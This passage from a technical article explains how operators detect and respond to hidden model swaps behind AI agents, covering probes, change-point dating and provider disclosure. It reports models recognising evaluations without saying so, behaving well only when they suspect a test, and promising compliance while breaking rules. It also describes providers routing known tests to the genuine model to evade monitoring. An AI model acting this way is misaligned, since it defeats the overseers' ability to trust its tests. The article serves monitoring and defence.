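
(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / exp(ε).

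Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more common under which model, and ε is the tolerance. If the two models' scores follow the same distribution, φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) are equal on average, so the gambler can't expect to profit. The test raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20 pounds. If any change is within the tolerance, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

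In one experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 4,000 prompts. Larger differences took far less data to detect. The test nearly always distinguished translations by two different models after 100 prompts.

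A practical way to choose the tolerance is to measure the effect of a harmless change. Richter and colleagues ran Llama 3 with two different sampling settings, found a distance of 0.0038 between the scores, and used that as the tolerance, ε. The test then detected all five versions of the model that they had trained on unrelated tasks. As they raised ε towards 0.076, the test stopped detecting these versions, one after another.

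The test suits a single audit better than endless monitoring. With a tolerance of 0.0038, a gambler who makes no bets has about 2% of the original pound left after 1,000 prompts. If a swap happens then, the remaining money has to grow about 900-fold to trigger an alarm, instead of 20-fold at the start. Restarting the test every week solves this, but allows up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average. The operator also needs to have saved enough answers from the old model, because a hosted model may no longer be available after a swap. The guarantee fails if the network has already learned from the answers it bets on.

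### Probing an agent through its tools

The probes described so far test a model's words or probabilities, but an agent also has to write tool calls in a strict format and correct them when they fail. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses these corrections to identify the model behind an agent.

Their probes are strings that are hard to copy, such as an identifier with an invisible Unicode character in the middle. The agent must pass the string unchanged to a tool that rejects any formatting error. Models split text into tokens differently, so some copy the string correctly and others change it. If the tool rejects the string, the harness returns the error message and the agent tries again.

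For each candidate model, Zhao and colleagues estimate how often each first outcome occurs and how often one type of repair follows another. If *E* is the first outcome and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the repairs, the probability of a session under model *M* is

P(*E* | *M*) × P(*r*₁ | *E*, *M*) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁, *E*, *M*) × …

The method adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all probes, with an adjustment that stops long sessions from dominating, and chooses the model with the highest total.

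With 50 probes, the method identified the right model out of six in 96% of trials, even though the system prompt told every substitute to claim to be GPT-4o. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order reduced accuracy to 77%, and using only the first outcome reduced it to 66.8%. Order helps distinguish the two sizes of Llama 3, which split text identically and made the same first errors. After those errors, the 8-billion-parameter model often cut the string short and got stuck, while the 70-billion-parameter model more often escaped the problem character correctly. Ten probes were enough for 92.8% accuracy.

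These results are promising for agents, but they cover only GPT-4o and five open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, all much older than the models that operators use in late 2026. Newer models may make too few copying errors for the method to identify them. The method also always names one of these six models, even if the agent runs on a different one. An operator could partly correct for this by checking whether the session was improbable under the expected model. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, the method named another model 2% of the time, so a daily test would produce about seven false alarms a year.

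The harness can also hide the signal. If it strips invisible characters or formats the arguments itself, the errors disappear, and if it ends the session after one failure, there are no repairs to compare.

### Choosing a probe

The methods answer different questions, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Meaning of a positive result |
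|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Very high: one step of fine-tuning | The model or the way the provider runs it has changed |
| B3IT | First output token and control of temperature | $2.2 a year for 15 requests an hour | Very high, if border inputs exist | The same |
| Model equality testing | Text and a reference sample | $146 a year for hourly sampling | Good for different models, poor for quantized copies | The wording or formatting differs on these prompts |
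| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers per test | Moderate for 4-bit copies, poor for 8-bit | The provider's answers differ from the local copy's |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Text, saved baseline answers and a scoring tool | Hundreds to thousands of prompts | Set by the operator | The scored behaviour has changed by more than the tolerance |
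| AgentTrace | Tools with strict formats, error messages and profiles of the candidates | 10 to 50 probes | Can separate two sizes of one model | One candidate fits best |

Most operators can reasonably run one of the first two methods every hour, because they cost almost nothing, and a behavioural test less often. If the behavioural test scores something that matters to the operator, such as attempts at forbidden calls, a positive result indicates whether the agent will do it more often, which a one-token probe can't show.

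### Harmless changes and missed swaps

The most sensitive probes also react to changes that make no practical difference. At one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. New GPUs or serving software can also shift the probabilities without noticeably affecting an agent's work. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions at the edge of their knowledge and compares their most likely answers, because such changes alter those answers far less often than the probabilities. A less sensitive probe like this raises fewer unnecessary alarms but also misses some small changes to the model.

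Probes can also miss large changes. The prompt "x" doesn't mention hacking or AI research, so it would not have detected the rerouting of Codex users or the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. Probes have to resemble the agent's real work to detect a swap triggered by topic. A coding agent's operator could include a few tasks that involve login code, though the provider might restrict the whole account if it repeatedly flags them.

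Routing causes a similar problem. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the share in the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, hourly probes have an 18% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once in a day. With sticky routing, they may never reach one. The operator should send probes from the same account, region and cloud platform as the agent. The operator should also keep every response as well as the averages, because one very unusual set of log probabilities can be a sign of a second model.

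Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with a list of known tests, send any matches to the genuine model and serve everything else from a cheaper one. The provider could easily spot a one-letter prompt sent every hour. It would find it much harder to single out ordinary questions that change from day to day, like those in the rank-based test, but these require a reference model or a large stock of saved answers.

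The model itself may also recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in AISI's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Models don't always disclose this. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

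Whether a model recognises a probe as a test matters little for a one-token probe, which measures probabilities and doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. It matters much more for a probe that gives the shop's agent a chance to exceed its refund limit. Two models could both refuse to exceed the limit whenever they suspect a test but behave very differently with real customers, and the probe would show no change. Realistic names, amounts and tool responses make a probe harder to recognise, but the operator still needs records of live sessions to detect this kind of change.

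## From an alarm to a decision

An alarm indicates that an agent's behaviour has probably changed, but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. An operator can undo its own release within minutes but can't undo a provider's. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and with the causes the operator can fix.

### Finding the cause

1. Check that the log is complete by comparing it with the tool servers' counts and the provider's bill. A lost field or a new format can look like a change in behaviour.
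2. List the operator's own releases, any tool outages and any shift in the mix of tasks around the time of the alarm.
3. Compare the returned model names with the expected ones, and read the provider's changelog.
4. Run the fixed test prompts (probes) against the endpoint.
5. Replay stored tasks in a test environment.

If another model scores the sessions, its version and prompt need checking along with the log. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that changing the judge's prompt can shift an evaluation's conclusions. Small edits to an agent's own prompts can also cause sudden formatting failures, so the list of releases should include even edits intended only as cleanup.

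The mix of tasks can affect how often a chart gives false alarms, even if the chart adjusts for that mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios for a chart of heart-surgery results and found that false alarms became more common as the patients' average risk fell. False alarms could likewise become more common if an agent's work shifts towards easy questions.

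A changelog can reveal a model swap that isn't visible in the response. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), the response did not disclose the change.

OpenAI's older interface also returns a `system_fingerprint`, which is supposed to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names over two months, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and the most common value never accounted for more than 19% of responses. A new fingerprint is therefore very weak evidence of a swap. The full set of values a name returns may be more useful,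 because two of the dated GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name. However, OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

A replay reruns the agent on past tasks, replacing each tool with a stand-in that returns the recorded results. Repeating the replay with the old harness, and then with test copies of the live tools, separates most of the causes.

| Check | Model changed | Harness changed | Tool changed | Tasks changed |
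|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | Unrelated to the operator's releases | A release | An outage or tool update | A holiday, campaign or new customer |
| Live sessions of one task type | New behaviour | New behaviour | New behaviour if they use the tool | Old behaviour |
| Probes sent to the endpoint | New answers | Old answers | Old answers | Old answers |
| Replay with current harness, recorded tool results | New behaviour | New behaviour | Old behaviour | Old behaviour |
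| Replay with old harness, recorded tool results | New behaviour | Old behaviour | Old behaviour | Old behaviour |
| Replay with current harness, live tools | New behaviour | New behaviour | New behaviour | Old behaviour |

Real results are often less clear. If the probes show a change but the replays don't, the provider has probably made a change that doesn't affect these tasks, and the alarm may have another cause. If the replays show a change but the probes don't, the provider may be rerouting requests by topic. If neither shows a change, the alarm was false, or the swap was brief or affected only some traffic.

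Replays also need enough sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forbidden calls from 2% to 3%, the online shop would need about 3,800 sessions from before the alarm and 3,800 from after it. For refund tasks alone, where the rate rises from 8% to 13%, about 590 sessions in each set are enough, and both sets together cost about $24 at two cents a session. The operator should run the first set before any alarm, because the old model may be unavailable afterwards.

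Besbes and colleagues explain that when Mozilla's detector finds a change in speed between two tested revisions of the software, the system tests the revisions in between, several times each, until it finds the one responsible. An agent's operator can do this with harness versions but not with a provider's past configurations.

Operators therefore often can't be sure whether the provider changed something. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could easily explain the difference.

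### Dating the change

A date narrows the search for a cause and determines which sessions people need to review. A CUSUM already contains an estimate. Let *W*ₖ be the plain sum of the evidence from the first *k* sessions, without resets. The CUSUM after *n* sessions equals *W*ₙ minus the lowest value of *W* so far, so it stands at zero whenever *W* reaches a new low. The data are most probable if the change came straight after the lowest point:

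*k̂* = the *k* < *n* with the smallest *W*ₖ.

The maximum likelihood estimate of when the change happened is the last time the CUSUM was at zero, as *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) notes. If the shop's chart raises an alarm at session 10,400 and was last at zero after session 10,100, the best estimate is that the new behaviour began with session 10,101.

This estimate has no margin of error. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, supply one that works with any detector. When the old and new rates are known, their method keeps every *k* for which

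*W*ₖ − *W*ₘᵢₙ < ln(2/(α*r*)),

where *W*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest value of *W*, α is the accepted chance of missing the true date, and *r* is the probability that the chart would have run that long without a false alarm. For α = 10% and an alarm ten days into monitoring, the limit is about 3.0. After a swap from 2% to 6%, the interval typically covers about 270 sessions, or six to seven hours. After a swap to 3%, it covers about 2,900 sessions, or three days.

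In simulations where the mean rose by one standard deviation, Saha and Ramdas's intervals contained the true date about 94% of the time, against a target of 90%. The intervals covered about 12 observations on average, and the mean detection delay was 13. The guarantee holds only if the alarm is real. The calculation still produces an interval after a false alarm, so an interval does not confirm that anything changed.

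The CUSUM's last zero can be a badly wrong estimate of when a change happened if the change is smaller than the chart was designed for. In *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time*, Assareh and Mengersen (2012) simulated heart-surgery patients with a change at patient 500 and a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. When the odds doubled, the average alarm came at patient 692 and the last zero was at 524. When the odds rose by only 41%, the alarm came at 1,139 and the last zero was at 904, because the sum could keep returning to zero after the change. A Bayesian method that also estimated the size of the change placed it at patient 527 for the doubling and 662 for the smaller rise. The shop's operator can similarly estimate the new rate for each possible date, as a generalised likelihood ratio chart does.

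If nobody can specify the old and new distributions, the operator can use the method in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026), which assumes only that the order of observations doesn't matter within the old data or within the new. Weekly cycles break this assumption, so the operator should apply the method to residuals. For a swap that has already ended, *Detection and Estimation of Multiple Transient Changes* (2021) estimates the start as the last zero of the CUSUM before its highest point, and the end as the highest point.

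A review should start from the early end of the interval, because missing an affected session is usually worse than reading an unaffected one. In the example, the review would start about 160 sessions before the estimated date and cover 460 sessions in total. About 21 of them would contain a forbidden call, and a script can list those for people to read first.

### A changed model and an acceptable one

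Whether the model has changed and whether its behaviour is acceptable are separate questions. In Facchini's audit, language models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, the pinned model `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average. A year later, under the same name, it gave them about €13,000 more, and the overall pattern of its biases differed significantly. The cause is unclear, because Facchini ran the full test only once on each date and the 2025 responses did not record which model had answered. But the model favoured elite founders both times, so a test that only checked for change could not have shown whether its behaviour was acceptable.

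A change can also make one measure of bias look better while the bias gets worse. Among the founders that DeepSeek's older model funded, those from elite universities received about €30,000 more than the others. With its successor, the gap fell to €9,000. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An operator who checked only the amounts would have accepted the new model as fairer.

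### Whether instructions and memory preserve behaviour

An operator may hope that an agent's instructions and stored memories will keep its behaviour the same after a model swap. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They define identity drift as a change in behaviour after a swap that is larger than the variation between runs of the same model with the same files.

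The researchers gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure. Each model faced 96 multiple-choice problems from 12 regulated fields, five times. It first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then chose an action, then answered someone who challenged the choice. A separate model judged whether the final choice followed the rules. The researchers repeated everything in fresh sessions to measure ordinary variation, and again without the description and memories, for a total of 5,760 runs.

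| Comparison | Difference in compliance, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, repeated | −0.5 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Gemma4-31B, repeated | −0.8 | −2.5 to 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, repeated | 0.2 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that two of the three swaps caused drift and that the third preserved the agent's behaviour. The evidence for drift between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because the interval barely excludes zero and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The last row also does not establish that GLM and DeepSeek behave alike, because its interval includes differences as large as the one between GLM and Gemma.

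The description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. An extra instruction, which told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, made no clear difference to any of the three. The format of the memories may matter too. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which records with fixed fields reliably survived a model upgrade, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points.

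Every model promised strong compliance in every run but broke the rules in 3% to 6% of runs, so asking an agent whether it will still follow the rules after a swap doesn't show whether it will. The experiment covered only one benchmark and one set of memories, which no model had built up through its own work, but an operator can easily copy its design.

### Responses and their costs

Narrowing the agent's permissions is the fastest response and doesn't require knowing the cause. The shop could halve the refund limit within minutes, but staff would have to handle more refunds. Alternatively, the shop could keep the limit and require human approval. At two minutes each, approving all 200 refund sessions a day would take almost seven hours. Approving only the largest quarter would take less than two hours but would miss misbehaviour in smaller refunds.

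Moving to another endpoint takes longer. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied code changes on GitHub that moved applications off retired models. The median change for an agent application touched five files and added 63 lines, compared with two files and six lines for applications that only sent prompts. These medians may be too low, because many of the changes Kim's software matched were not real migrations. In the manually checked sample, applications with agents, retrieval or fine-tuning needed 224 to 411 lines. Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to another provider. Few projects seem to have tested the result, since only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Moving to a new endpoint is also a model swap, so it needs its own baseline.

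Repeating the safety evaluation tests whether the new behaviour is acceptable. *The Moving Target* (2026), which followed three generations of each of four open-source model lines, warns against assuming that trust-benchmark scores carry over to a new version. Chishti and colleagues propose that operators write down requirements in advance, test each kind of risk separately and block an update that fails any requirement. For a coding assistant, they suggest that 95% of database code should pass its tests, all structured output should be valid and no code should fail a security check. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. A zero-failure requirement also needs a large test, because 25 clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%.

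Facchini recommends a new audit after every retirement notice, redirect or changed fingerprint. The first two are sensible triggers, but Ristea and Mavroudis's results suggest that changes in OpenAI's fingerprints would trigger audits constantly.

Accepting the change is reasonable if the new behaviour stays within the operator's absolute limits and people have read some of the new sessions. This option requires the least immediate work, but the operator becomes responsible for any problem the evaluation missed. A named person should therefore make the decision and record the reasons.

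### When to reset the baseline

The operator should set a new baseline only after a lasting change in the model or the harness, and only once somebody has accepted the new behaviour. After a false alarm, the operator should restart the chart at zero and keep the old baseline. After a tool outage, it should set the affected days aside, and after a change in tasks, it should correct the adjustment for task type.

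The new baseline should contain only data from after the change. Saha and Ramdas's distribution-free method gives a latest plausible date for the change, so the operator can build the baseline from sessions after that date. Until enough sessions have accumulated, the operator can use wider control limits and keep any extra approvals in place.

The baseline also needs to be reset after an improvement. If a swap lowers the shop's rate of forbidden calls from 2% to 1% and the baseline stays at 2%, a later swap that doubles the rate back to 2% will look normal.

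Resetting the baseline after every alarm can make a high rate of misbehaviour count as normal. Suppose each of four successive swaps raises the shop's rate by half, from 2% to 3%, 4.5%, 6.8% and finally 10%. The chart detects every swap, and each time the software adopts the new rate as the baseline. After the fourth reset, the chart shows the agent as in control even though it attempts a forbidden call in one session out of ten. Keeping the original baseline and comparing each new one with it would show the fivefold rise.

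### What providers could do

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if providers reported their changes. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, addresses the related problem that researchers can't reproduce results when a hosted model changes. It proposes that the conference require a small package with papers whose main claims depend on such models. The package would contain probes for properties that should stay fixed (such as valid tool calls or refusals), machine-readable details of the model and settings, and a script to rerun the probes. An agent's operator could use the same package after an alarm.

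The paper also recommends that providers give behaviour its own version numbers and publish machine-readable changelogs, so that the harness could mark each change on the control chart automatically. It predicts that people would then find the causes of changed results faster, but this remains to be tested. Chauvin goes further and asks providers to disclose every change to their models or infrastructure, and to return log probabilities where there is little risk of someone copying the model.

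Providers currently commit to much less than this. Facchini examined the public terms and documentation of six companies in October 2026 and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. Documented notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where a comparison was possible, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six in their policies, though OpenAI's policy allows exceptions. Large customers may have better private contracts.

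Providers have ordinary reasons to make changes without announcing them, including maintenance, safety improvements, capacity management and gradual releases, as Ristea and Mavroudis note. Announcing a new safeguard can also help people evade it, which was part of Anthropic's explanation for the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. And a notice for every change could be useless if configurations vary as much as OpenAI's fingerprints suggest. Providers would have to decide which changes matter, but they can't test every customer's agent. A bug in image handling is serious for a shop whose agent inspects photos of damaged goods, but trivial for one whose agent handles only text.

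Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a technical solution called attestation. The provider would run the model in a protected part of the hardware that signs each answer and ties the signature to specific weights and settings. The operator could then check, without seeing the weights, that the configuration was the same as last month. This requires suitable hardware, a system for managing the keys and a provider willing to set it up honestly. Attestation would show whether the configuration had changed, but the operator would still have to test whether the new one behaved acceptably.
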